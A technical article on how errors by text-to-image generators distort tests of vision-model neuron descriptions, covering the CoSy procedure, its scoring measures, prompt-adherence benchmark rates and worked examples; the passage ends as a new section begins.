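# Image-generator errors as confounds in tests of vision neuron descriptions

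## How generated images are used to test a neuron description

A vision model is a neural network that processes an image through a series of layers, the last of which outputs an answer such as "fire truck". A neuron is one unit of the network, such as a channel of a convolutional layer or one coordinate of a layer's output, and its activation is the number it computes for a given image. Anyone with access to the model's internals can read a neuron's activation for any image. Some neurons have high activations on images that share something nameable, such as dogs or striped fabric, and low activations on most others. A description is a word or phrase for what makes a neuron respond. Researchers use descriptions to find out what a model relies on, but descriptions can be wrong.

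One way to test a description is to give it to a text-to-image generator, a model that draws images from a written prompt, and measure whether the neuron responds to the images. If the description "dogs" is correct, for example, the neuron should respond to generated pictures of dogs. The test is reliable only if the images show what the description says and nothing else that could activate the neuron, but generated images often don't meet this condition. As a result, a correct description can fail the test or an incorrect one can pass.

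In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) propose that a neuron description should approximate, in terms a person can understand, the function from an input image to the neuron's activation. By that standard, a good description identifies both the images that make the neuron respond and those that do not.

### Where descriptions come from

A vision model can have thousands of neurons, so software writes most of the descriptions. Network Dissection, an early method, uses photographs in which people have outlined the objects, materials and colours. It measures how much the area where the neuron is active overlaps with each outline, and returns the concept that overlaps most. INVERT needs labels but no outlines, and returns the label, or the logical combination of labels, whose images the neuron best separates from the rest. CLIP-Dissect does not need labelled images.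 It uses CLIP, a model that measures the similarity of images and texts by placing them in one space, to pick the word from a long list that best fits the images the neuron responds to. MILAN writes a caption for the image regions with the highest activations instead of choosing from a list.

Newer methods use language models to write the descriptions, and some already use an image generator at this stage. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes a concept, a generator draws five images of it, and the neuron's mean activation on those images becomes the concept's score. The language model receives this score before proposing another concept. For one neuron in a scene-recognition network, the best candidate was "pool table" at the start of the loop and "weightlifting" at the end. MAIA is an agent that runs its own experiments. It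 is built on a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text). MAIA's instructions in *AnyBottle* (2026) list tools for fetching the photographs with the highest activations, generating and editing images, and reading the neuron's response.

Most describers, though, start from photographs that happened to activate the neuron and guess what they have in common, which is usually several things. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows a neuron whose high-activation photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Examining the same photographs more closely will not settle which description is right, but new images might.

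### Why the test uses generated images

To test a description as plain as "dog", a tester could use photographs that someone has already labelled, but many descriptions are now more specific. One in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reads "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet". Another, in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), names green vegetation and then narrows it to the textures, veins and shapes of leaves, grass and plants. Photo collections are rarely sorted by such phrases, and Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, call gathering concept images by hand labour-intensive and often impractical. Testers can instead use an image generator to produce the images from the phrase alone.

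Ji and colleagues give a second reason for using generated images. A pattern observed in existing photographs may come from the photo collection rather than the neuron. Generating an image and then measuring the neuron's activation is closer to an experiment, because the tester chooses the input.

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) used an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to make 200 images for each of six concepts, including "pews", "arches" and "brass", and someone then had to go through the images to remove errors and artifacts. An automatic test of hundreds of neurons skips this manual step.

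### The CoSy procedure

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned the idea into a fixed procedure (the name is short for Concept Synthesis). Suppose a describer has given some neuron the description "coffee mug". The test then runs like this:

1. Put the description into a prompt template. For networks that recognise objects the template is "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]", and for networks that recognise scenes it is "photo of [concept]". Kopf and colleagues chose these from five wordings by checking which gave images closest to real photographs of the same classes.
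2. Give the prompt to Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an openly available generator, and have it draw 50 images.
3. Run the vision model on the 50 images and record the neuron's activation for each. A convolutional neuron gives a grid of values, one for each region of the image, and the procedure averages the grid into a single number.
4. Do the same with control images. These are ordinary photographs, usually the validation set that goes with the model's training data, such as that of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.
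5. Compare the two sets of activations.

Kopf and colleagues make the comparison with two scores. Write $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for the activations on the control images and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ for those on the generated images, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. One score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{n\,m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i<b_j]$$

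$\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the double sum counts the pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control image. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

The other score is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

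$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{s_a},\qquad s_a=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

The mean activation difference measures how far the neuron's mean activation on the generated images is from its mean on the control images, in standard deviations of the control activations. It has no upper limit, and a few very high activations can raise it, whereas the AUC depends only on the order of the values.

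SIEVE, the framework of Ji and colleagues, has a stricter measure, the activation rate:

$$\mathrm{AR}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[b_j>T]$$

The threshold $T$ separates the top 1% of the neuron's activations on ordinary images from the rest. The activation rate is the share of generated images that activate the neuron above $T$, so a random batch of ordinary photographs would have a rate of about 0.01. For the neuron with the two rival descriptions, the rate was 0.26 on images of small round beards and 0.98 on images of curly dense coats.

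A small example with invented numbers shows how far the three measures can differ. Three control images have activations of 0, 1 and 2, and four generated images have 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 4. The generated image has the higher activation in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The control activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have a mean of 2.5, so the MAD is 1.5. If $T$ is 3.5, only one of the four generated images exceeds it, so the activation rate is 0.25. The description scores fairly well on the AUC and poorly on the activation rate because the AUC counts any response above the control activations, while the activation rate counts only responses near the top of the neuron's range. Once nearly every generated image has a higher activation than nearly every control image, the AUC can hardly rise, which is one reason Zaigrajew and colleagues guided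 their search by plain mean activation instead.

### From the description to the score

The score stands at the end of a chain of inference:

description → prompt → images → activations → score

Concluding from a high score that a description is right means assuming that the prompt expresses the description, that the images show what the prompt asks for, that the activations reflect this content, and that the score captures the difference from ordinary images. If the score is low, it is unclear which assumption failed, or whether all of them held and the description is wrong. A high score can also mislead, because the neuron may respond strongly to the images for a reason the description doesn't mention.

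A prompt template can cause problems by adding words that the description did not contain. "Close up", for example, suits a mug but not a harbour. The template that Astolfi and colleagues use for objects asks for the object "in action and in its natural setting", and also for "minimal background distractions". A generator that follows the first request will surround the object with things that are not being tested. Zaigrajew and colleagues add a random camera angle and lighting to each prompt for variety, and found that these additions often overshadowed very abstract concepts. The score then falls, even though the description may be accurate.

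A correct image can produce a low activation just because the object in it is small, since the activation is an average over the neuron's grid of responses. Suppose a neuron produces a 7 by 7 grid and responds to a mug with a value of 9.8 in the one cell where the mug is, and with 0 everywhere else (these numbers are again invented). The average is 0.2. If the mug filled half the grid and each of those cells had the same value, the average would be about 5. Generated images may also look unlike photographs even when they show the right content. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) found that 42 of a layer's 64 neurons responded more weakly on average to generated images than to photographs, although the prompts listed the same scene and objects as the matching photographs.

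The last step, from activations to score, can mislead even when every generated image is perfect. Nobody has checked the control images for the concept, so some of them contain it, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. Suppose a share $q$ of the control images contain the concept, and the neuron responds to these just as it does to the generated ones. A generated image then produces the higher activation in every pair with the other control images but in only about half of the pairs with these, which caps the AUC at $1-q/2$. A single ImageNet class has 50 of the 50,000 validation photographs, so the cap is 0.9995 and the effect is negligible. If 30% of the control photographs contained green vegetation (an invented figure), a flawless description of a vegetation neuron could not score above 0.85.

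Oikarinen and colleagues also found that both CoSy scores favour descriptions that are too narrow. For example, if a neuron responds to all pets but is described as "dog", the description scores high because generated dogs activate the neuron and the test doesn't check cats. To measure this bias, they deleted half of a correct concept's labels at random and checked whether the score dropped. Ordinary correlation dropped for 99% of neurons, the MAD for 60%, and the version of the AUC that CoSy uses for only 53%. Because of this bias, they advise against relying on such scores alone, but not against using generated images. One remedy they propose is to add a second measurement on real images, which can detect what the description leaves out.

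### Four ways an image can depart from its prompt

The remaining link, from prompt to image, depends on the generator's prompt adherence, which is the degree to which a generated image shows what its prompt describes. Failures of adherence can remove the concept under test or introduce a confound, which is something that varies with the tested concept and could produce the response by itself. The examples below are invented unless a source is named.

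A missing concept is one that the prompt names but the image does not show, because the generator left it out or drew something else. For example, a generator trained on very few images of astrolabes might draw clocks instead. A neuron that responds to astrolabes would then not activate, and its correct description would fail the test. With the same images, the wrong description "astrolabe" would pass for a neuron that responds to clocks. Zaigrajew and colleagues encountered a real case with the phrase "weighted axis", for which their generator could not produce a suitable image.

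Added context is content that the generator usually draws with a concept even though the prompt did not request it. For example, images generated from a prompt for a boat nearly always include water. If a neuron responds to water but a describer has called it a boat neuron, these images will reliably activate it and the false description will get a high score. This can happen even when the boats are drawn well, so improving how they are drawn would not fix the error.

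In a binding error, the generator gives an attribute from the prompt to the wrong object. For example, a prompt for a black dog on a white sofa may yield a white dog on a black sofa. If a neuron responds to black dogs on white sofas, this image doesn't show what it responds to, so its true description looks false, even though the image contains a dog, a sofa, black and white. SDXL, the generator in CoSy, is much worse at matching attributes to objects than at drawing single objects. *CoF-T2I* (2026) reports that SDXL scores 0.23 for colour attribution and 0.98 for single objects on GenEval, an automatic test of prompt following.

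A default rendering is the narrow, typical version of a concept that a generator draws when the prompt leaves details open. Generators that follow prompts well can still produce default renderings. Astolfi and colleagues describe OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 as precise in following instructions but prone to recurring styles. Suppose a generator is given the prompt "apple" fifty times and draws a shiny red apple each time. A neuron that responds to anything round, red and shiny will activate on all fifty images, and the description "apple" will score near the top of the scale. The test includes no green or sliced apples, which would not activate the neuron, and no red billiard ball, which would.

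## How often image generators depart from the prompt

How much these errors distort a neuron test depends on how common they are. A tester needs to know the adherence rate, $p$, which is the share of images generated for a prompt that show the requested concept. Nobody publishes this rate for neuron descriptions. Existing benchmarks use a fixed list of prompts and a rule for grading the images, and they report average success rates for kinds of request.

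### Error rates by kind of request

Generators rarely fail to draw a single ordinary object, but they fail more often when asked for two. *Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) tested six openly available generators on GenEval, with four images per prompt. GenEval has 553 prompts and grades images with an object detector and fixed rules. For single objects, SDXL's success rate was 98%, matching the figure given earlier, and FLUX.1[dev], a larger openly available model from 2024, reached 99%. For two objects, the rates were 66% for SDXL and 79% for FLUX.1[dev].

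SDXL's trouble with colours also starts with the second object, since it gave a single object the right colour in 86% of cases.

An object detector can miss things that a person would notice, so human grades are a useful comparison. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) listed 27 ways generators fail and wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand to provoke each one. They gave the prompts to five diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, and people marked each image as a success or a failure. FLUX.1[dev] succeeded on 51% of prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 40%, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 31%, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 24% and SDXL on 21%.

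The table gives success rates in per cent for SDXL and FLUX.1[dev], in that order. The last column comes from Imag-Eval, a human-graded benchmark from 2026, and uses prompts that combine many requirements.

| Request | GenEval | FineGRAIN | Imag-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 98 / 99 | – | – |
| Two objects | 66 / 79 | – | – |
| Colours on the right objects | 21 / 47 | 40 / 93 | 16 / 88 |
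| Textures on the right objects | – | 23 / 43 | – |
| Shapes on the right objects | – | 3 / 60 | – |
| Number of objects | 41 / 72 | 0 / 0 | 17 / 56 |
| Position | 11 / 19 | 10 / 50 | 34 / 69 |

The same generator's success rate can vary widely between benchmarks. FLUX.1[dev] gets 72% of GenEval's counting prompts right and none of those in FineGRAIN, where a typical prompt asks for exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas on a circular plate. When Hayes and colleagues varied the number of objects, FLUX.1[dev] succeeded on 66% of prompts with one object, 10% with two and 3% with three. SDXL succeeded on 14% with one object, compared with 98% on GenEval. Because the generator is the same, the differences between benchmarks must come from the rest of the prompt and from how strictly the graders judged. These rates are also rough, since one image changes the rate by three or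 four percentage points when a category has fewer than 30 prompts.

*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) is a larger set that covers texture and relations between objects. It has 8,000 prompts in eight categories, with 300 per category for testing. A typical texture prompt is "A rubber ball and a plastic bottle". A question-answering model scores colour, shape and texture, an object detector scores counts and positions, and CLIP similarity is used to score interactions such as holding or wearing. In tests by Shahabadi and colleagues, SDXL scored 0.59 on colour, 0.52 on texture, 0.22 on left-right and up-down position, and 0.50 on counting. FLUX.1[dev] scored 0.75, 0.64, 0.27 and 0.61 on the same measures.

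These scores aren't success rates. The counting score gives half of its credit for drawing the right kinds of object, whatever their number. If the prompt is "one pear and three knives" and the image has one pear and two knives, the score is 0.75. A generator that always drew the right kinds of object but never the right number would score 0.50, which is what SDXL scored. The interaction score is even less informative, because all six generators scored between 0.308 and 0.316. These scores can help rank generators in some categories, but a tester can't use them as a value for $p$.

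### When a description has several requirements

Many descriptions ask for more than one thing. "Bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" has only seven words, but the image must contain a bride, a dress, a bouquet, the colour white on the dress, the wedding style, and the act of holding. If a description has $k$ requirements, and the generator meets requirement $i$ in a share $p_i$ of images independently of the others, then the share of images that meet all of them is

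$$p=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i .$$

If an image generator meets each of a prompt's five requirements 95% of the time, and errors are independent, about 77% of its images will meet all five ($0.95^5\approx 0.77$). In a CoSy test with 50 images, about 11 would fail at least one requirement. At 90% each, the share of fully correct images drops to 59%.

The product assumes that the five failures are independent. If they always occurred in the same images, 95% of images would be fully correct, and if no two ever occurred in the same image, 75% would be. The product is near the bottom of that range.

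Real generators can do worse than the product of their success rates on the separate requirements, because adding a requirement also makes the others harder to meet. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) studied this with 1,140 prompts that combine requirements on number, position, size, colour, emotion and written text. The easy prompts have up to two instances of each object and the hard ones up to five. Fourteen people annotated the images. Averaged over the generators, accuracy was 71% lower on the hard prompts than on the easy ones for counting, and 19% lower for colour.

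Harder prompts also tend to be longer, so length could explain their lower accuracy. To separate the two, Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque fitted a regression of accuracy on both prompt length and the number of objects and constraints. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of objects and constraints was associated with a drop of 0.36 standard deviations in counting accuracy, 0.19 in position accuracy and 0.13 in colour accuracy. Length had no clear effect on any of the three. In a subset of prompts with similar lengths, accuracy on most skills still fell as difficulty rose. Image generators may therefore depart from even a short neuron description if it includes several objects or constraints.

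Extra requirements in a prompt reduce accuracy much more for some generators than for others. SDXL's colour accuracy averaged 0.52 over all combinations of skills, but was 0.16 when the prompt tested every skill at once. FLUX.1[dev] showed no such drop, scoring 0.86 and 0.88. SDXL's drop is large, but small differences between models mean little because the study generated one image per prompt and annotators could tell from the file names which model had made it.

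The ConceptMix benchmark uses prompts that combine one to seven concepts and measures the share of images that match the whole prompt. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share fell from 92.8% with one concept to 49.6% with seven for Qwen-Image, an openly available generator, and from 94.2% to 51.3% for GPT-Image-1. If each concept failed independently at the one-concept rate, the seven-concept figures would be 59% and 66%. A vision-language model had first picked the best of 16 images for Qwen-Image and the best of 12 for GPT-Image-1, so a tester who keeps every image, as CoSy does, should expect lower rates. Having a model criticise the images and an editor correct them raised Qwen-Image's seven-concept rate to 66.5%.

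### Tests of the newest generators

Recent generators score around 0.90 on GenEval, so the benchmark no longer separates the best ones. Two tests from the second half of 2026 use harder prompts.

*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, August 2026) took its prompts from about 7,000 descriptions that people had written of real photographs. A language model rated how hard each would be to draw, and the 48 hardest were used. This is closer to neuron testing than most benchmarks are, because neuron describers also usually start from photographs. For each image, GPT-5.4-Pro listed four to eight weighted requirements and a set of possible errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided which ones applied. The score is the weight of the requirements met minus the penalties for errors, as a percentage of the total weight.

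Gemini 3 Pro Image (also called Nano Banana Pro) scored 84.8, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. The top two missed an average of 0.5 requirements per image, and the other two missed 1.4. The generators also introduced between 0.8 and 1.7 other errors per image, mostly garbled text and distorted shapes, but also objects that weren't in the prompt. The grader counted 9 such cases for Gemini 3 Pro Image and 15 for Hunyuan 3.0.

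One prompt described a car-shaped mailbox. FLUX.2 and Ideogram 3.0 both drew an ordinary mailbox with wheels attached. If "car-shaped mailbox" were a neuron's description, these images would lack the feature being tested, even though the sign, the snow and the background were mostly right. The narrow gap between the top two generators is weak evidence that one is better, because the grader belongs to the same model family as the winner and each generator had one attempt per prompt. The gap of about 17 points between the top two and the rest is harder to attribute to these limitations.

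*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), the October test, is much harsher. Hu, Bell and Zheng used AI to help write 801 prompts and made them as difficult as they could. One prompt asks for 23 dice that sum to 131, and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. A vision-language model marks the evidence in each image, for example by drawing a box around every die, and for most tasks a program then checks the constraints. Under the strict score, an image has to satisfy all of them.

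| Generator | Strict score, % |
|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 3.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.3 |

Part of the difficulty is working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the pictures, reached 40.5. Hu and colleagues caution that their scores don't measure performance on easy prompts. Few neuron descriptions require calculations like summing 23 dice, so a tester using Nano Banana Pro shouldn't expect three quarters of the images to be wrong.

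### How far behind the generators in neuron studies are

Neuron studies have mostly used older generators than these. Visual-TCAV used Stable Diffusion 1.5, CoSy used SDXL, and other studies have used FLUX.1[dev]. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which tests descriptions of neurons in monkey visual cortex, used Google's Imagen 4.

*OneIG-Bench* (2025) compares all four generators with the same grader. Its adherence test has about 700 prompts for objects, portraits and stylised pictures. GPT-4o turns each prompt into questions about the image, and a smaller vision-language model answers them. The score is the share of questions with the right answer, except that questions about an object's details get no credit if the main question fails. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.565, SDXL 0.688, FLUX.1[dev] 0.786 and Imagen 4 0.857. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) lists a score of 0.882 for Qwen-Image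 on the same benchmark.

By this measure, SDXL loses 31% of the available points, about 2.6 times Qwen-Image's 12%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 loses 44%. Imagen 4, which was used in the study of monkey neurons, scores close to the top, so another generator would have followed the prompts little better.

SDXL scores even lower when humans grade the images. On prompts that combined all of Imag-Eval's skills, Gemini 3.1 Flash got 96% of colours and 70% of counts right, while SDXL got 16% and 17%. FLUX.1[dev] was much closer to the newer Gemini model, with 88% and 56%.

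This matters little for a description like "dog", because SDXL draws single objects almost every time. SDXL is less reliable with detailed descriptions, which newer describers produce. A CoSy test with SDXL could therefore favour a vague description over a more precise one just because SDXL can draw the vague one.

### Why a benchmark rate is not the adherence rate of a description

Benchmark prompts mostly describe ordinary things. Imag-Eval takes its objects from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, and Huang and colleagues removed uncommon objects by hand from the list used for their counting prompts. The prompts in *OneIG-Bench* reflect what users commonly request "rather than rare or specialized contexts". Neuron descriptions include phrases like "curly dense coat" and "weighted axis", the second of which the generator used by Zaigrajew and colleagues failed to depict.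 A generator's success with benches and apples is weak evidence that it can depict either phrase.

Descriptions also tend to be phrases, while most benchmark prompts are sentences. In *OneIG-Bench*, FLUX.1[dev] scored 0.791 on prompts in natural language and 0.759 on phrases and lists of tags. SDXL's score hardly changed, from 0.688 to 0.685. So phrasing seems to lower scores by a few hundredths at most, and the descriptions' unusual content is probably the bigger problem.

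Some neurons respond to properties that are hard to specify in words. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond to edges at a particular angle, and *Letting the neural code speak* notes that the generator has no way to draw an edge at the angle a given neuron responds to most strongly. The experimenters got around this by rotating each generated image through a full circle and keeping the version with the strongest predicted response. A generator could score highly on a benchmark of coloured objects and still have this problem.

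An image can convey an abstract description to a person and still lack the visual pattern that the neuron responds to. The human graders in FineGRAIN passed 92% of FLUX.1[dev]'s images of abstract concepts and 69% of SDXL's, but these rates measure only whether each image conveyed the concept to a person. A person might accept a bird, an open road or a broken chain as an image of "freedom" (an invented example), while a neuron that responds to open roads would activate on only some of those images.

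Averages over prompts also hide whether a generator's errors are spread across all concepts or concentrated in a few, which matters for neuron tests. Suppose a generator succeeds on 80% of a benchmark's prompts, with one image for each. It might draw every concept correctly four times out of five, or draw four out of five concepts perfectly and the fifth never. In the first case, every description loses some images. In the second, most descriptions are tested fairly, but the rest cannot pass. This difference is decisive for CoSy, which draws 50 images from a single prompt. Results from FineGRAIN and Imag-Eval can't distinguish the two cases because both drew only one image per prompt from each generator.

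The adherence rate therefore has to come from images generated from the description under test. Counting the images that show the concept gives a usable estimate. If 40 of 50 do, $p$ is about 0.8, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. Even if all 50 do, a true failure rate of up to about 6% remains plausible. The obstacle is the number of images, since a person would have to look through 25,000 for a CoSy test of 500 neurons with one description each.

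## Concepts that are missing or drawn wrongly

How much a missing concept distorts the score depends on how often the generator fails to draw it and what the failed images show instead. Both vary widely between descriptions, and knowing why the generator fails helps predict which descriptions will have distorted scores.

### Why generators miss a concept

Generators learn what a phrase looks like from captioned images, so they do worse with phrases that appear in few captions. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that both CLIP and generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 perform better on concepts that appear more often in training data. Kopf and colleagues list missing training data among CoSy's limitations and suggest examining the generator's training set, which requires access to it.

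A combination can be rare even if each of its words is common. *RADIANCE* (2026) gives the example of a dolphin with thorns. The generator's training images include many ordinary dolphins and almost no thorny ones, so the image drifts toward an ordinary dolphin and the thorns disappear. This can happen even if the generator draws thorns well on their own. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same drift for "a shrimp made of steel" and "a yawning orange". The car-shaped mailbox that two generators turned into an ordinary mailbox on wheels is probably another case.

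Methods for generating rare concepts have limits. *ADAPT* (2026) reports that methods that help with some rare concepts still do poorly on the prompt "a horned bearded spotted raccoon smiling". *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) says its method can fail when a concept is too far from anything in the generator's training data.

Words with two meanings cause a different problem. *Follow the Flow* (2025) notes that generators often default to the most common sense of words like "bat", "bow" and "crane". If a neuron responds to the bird but the generator draws construction cranes in all 50 images, the description "crane" would score near chance. The description is partly at fault because it is ambiguous, and "crane (bird)" would be better for human readers too. But one-word descriptions are common. In CoSy's comparison of describers, CLIP-Dissect chose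 from the 20,000 most common English words and the dataset's class names.

Sometimes a generator draws both senses of an ambiguous word in one image. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) found that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 did this in about 80% of images for prompts that suggested both senses, such as "a fan at a hot sport event". Without such context, most of the words produced only one sense. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 generators, including SDXL and FLUX.1[dev], on 171 ambiguous words, with 50 images per word. People found more than one sense in only about 5% of the images. Other images showed none of the listed senses, and "bat" often produced Batman. Mixed images are therefore a smaller problem for neuron tests than a generator that always draws the same wrong sense.

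Abstract descriptions are hard to draw because many different images fit them and none is typical. For example, a generator can't draw "white areas" without drawing some particular thing that is white. Other phrases in the prompt, such as "aerial view" and "cinematic lighting", have an obvious visual meaning, so they may determine most of what the image shows instead of the vague concept.

### How failed images change the score

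The effect on the AUC follows from its definition. For each generated image, take the share of control images with a lower activation. The AUC is the average of these shares over all the generated images. If a fraction $p$ of the images show the concept and the rest do not, the average splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = p\cdot \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{shown}} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{absent}}$$

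The first AUC on the right uses only the images that show the concept, and the second uses only those that don't. The MAD and the activation rate mix in the same way. The generated images affect the MAD only through their mean, because the control mean and standard deviation stay fixed, and the activation rate is also an average over the generated images.

Take two invented descriptions of one neuron. The first is correct and has an AUC of 0.95 on images that show its concept, but the generator shows the concept in only 60% of images. If the neuron responds to the failed images as it does to controls, their AUC is 0.5, and the observed score is

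$$0.6\times 0.95 + 0.4\times 0.5 = 0.77 .$$

The second description is less accurate, with an AUC of 0.85, but the generator always draws it correctly, so the test ranks it first. The correct description would rank first only if $p$ were above about 0.78.

Switching to another measure doesn't solve the problem. If the MAD is 4 on correct images and 0 on failed ones, a $p$ of 0.6 reduces it to 2.4. At the same $p$, an activation rate of 0.98 falls to about 0.59.

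It is reasonable to assume that failed images act like controls on average, but not for a single neuron. Kopf and colleagues measured how neurons respond to generated images of randomly chosen classes. The average AUC was close to chance, between 0.44 and 0.49 for the four networks tested, but the standard deviation across neurons was more than 0.2. Unrelated images could therefore easily have an AUC of 0.3 or 0.7 for a given neuron. In the example above, the correct description would score 0.69 in the first case and 0.85 in the second.

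Failed images can also make a false description look true. In the earlier example, a neuron that responds to clocks has the wrong description "astrolabe". Suppose the generator draws a clock in 90% of the images, with an AUC of 0.98, and an astrolabe in the other 10%, with an AUC of 0.5 (these numbers are invented too). The description then scores 0.93. A higher adherence rate would lower this score but raise the score of a correct description.

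An AUC of 0.77 could therefore come from a good description whose concept the generator often fails to draw, or from a mediocre description whose concept it always draws. The individual activations are more informative than the average. If 40% of the images have failed, their activations may form a separate group near the control values. But two groups can also appear when every image is correct and the neuron responds to only some versions of the concept, such as green apples but not red ones. Someone has to look at the images to tell these cases apart, and can then discard the failed ones before scoring.

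### MILAN's low scores in CoSy

Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare three describers on six networks, with 50 randomly selected neurons from each. The average AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, and from 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN. MILAN's descriptions included "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns". Kopf and colleagues think its scores were low probably in significant part because such phrases are hard to draw.

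The mixture formula shows roughly how large this contribution would have to be. On ResNet-18, MILAN averaged 0.61 and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.93. If both describers were equally accurate and failed images acted like controls, MILAN's concepts would have to appear about a quarter as often as CLIP-Dissect's, since $0.11/0.43\approx 0.26$. On ResNet-50, where MILAN averaged 0.44, its concepts would have to be missing from practically every image. Drawing failures on this scale are plausible for the description "nothing" but not for a whole set of descriptions, so many of MILAN's descriptions were probably wrong or too vague.

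A measurement that uses no generated images supports the same conclusion. Ji and colleagues used a text-similarity model to compare descriptions of output neurons with the names of the classes those neurons represent. MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 and CLIP-Dissect's scored 0.45. This evidence isn't decisive, because a description such as "white areas" would be unlike any class name even if it described the neuron well.

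Kopf and colleagues also argue that trouble with abstract concepts comes partly from the quality of the descriptions, since people should be able to understand an explanation. On this view, a description that a generator can't draw may deserve its low score.

This argument is convincing for "nothing", which would not help anyone predict which images activate the neuron. It is much less convincing for "white areas", because anyone can judge how much of a photograph is white and predict the neuron's activation from that. Oikarinen and colleagues hold that a description should approximate the function from images to activations, and "white areas" could be an excellent description by that standard. The concept is hard to draw because it has no typical picture, but people can still understand it.

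The distinction matters most for a network's early layers, where neurons tend to respond to colours, edges and textures. In tests of ResNet-18, Kopf and colleagues found that every describer generally scored lower in early layers, and that the describers often named complex objects for neurons that detected simple patterns. Those descriptions deserved low scores, but if a describer correctly identified a neuron's preference for diagonal edges, the generator might draw a staircase or a roof, and the score might be no higher.

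### Generated and real images of the same concept

Astolfi and colleagues compared generated images with real photographs for 41 concepts, most of them ordinary words. For each concept, they used 50 to 120 photographs and made 200 images with each of three generators: Flux 1.1 Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and GPT-Image-1. They ran all the images through four image classifiers and computed a concept vector for each set.

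In the version of the method behind Astolfi and colleagues' main results, a concept vector has one number for each neuron in a layer. That number is roughly the neuron's mean activation on the concept images minus its mean on unrelated images, which is the numerator of the MAD. They then measured the cosine similarity between the vectors from real and generated images. It would be 1 if both sets produced the same pattern of differences across the neurons, and 0 if the patterns were unrelated.

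The average similarity was 0.54 for Flux, 0.54 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. These averages hide large differences between concepts, and between generators for the same concept:

| Concept | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast iron | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Plastic | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Chequered | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Cloister | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
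| Honeycombed | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Steeple | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

How familiar a word is to people is a poor guide to how well generated images will represent it. For Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, generated cloisters (covered walkways around a monastery courtyard) matched real ones much better than generated plastic matched real plastic, even though more people know the word "plastic" than "cloister".

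A low similarity doesn't prove that the concept was missing from the generated images, since they may differ from the photographs in other ways. Astolfi and colleagues treated cast iron as an object, so the prompt asked for it "in action and in its natural setting", which suits a frying pan better than a material. The generated images of a concept were also more alike than the photographs, with an average CLIP similarity to one another of between 0.86 and 0.91, compared with 0.74 for the photographs. Less varied images could produce a different vector even if they all showed the concept correctly.

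Whatever its cause, the mismatch can change a conclusion about the model. Astolfi and colleagues also estimated how much each concept contributes to a classifier's decision. For the class "waffle iron", they put the importance of cast iron at 0.13 using photographs, but between 0.03 and 0.04 using generated images. An analyst with only the generated images would have concluded that cast iron contributed little to the decision.

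### When generated images decide which description wins

When a describer uses generated images to choose its answer, drawing failures can also keep a concept from ever becoming the neuron's description.

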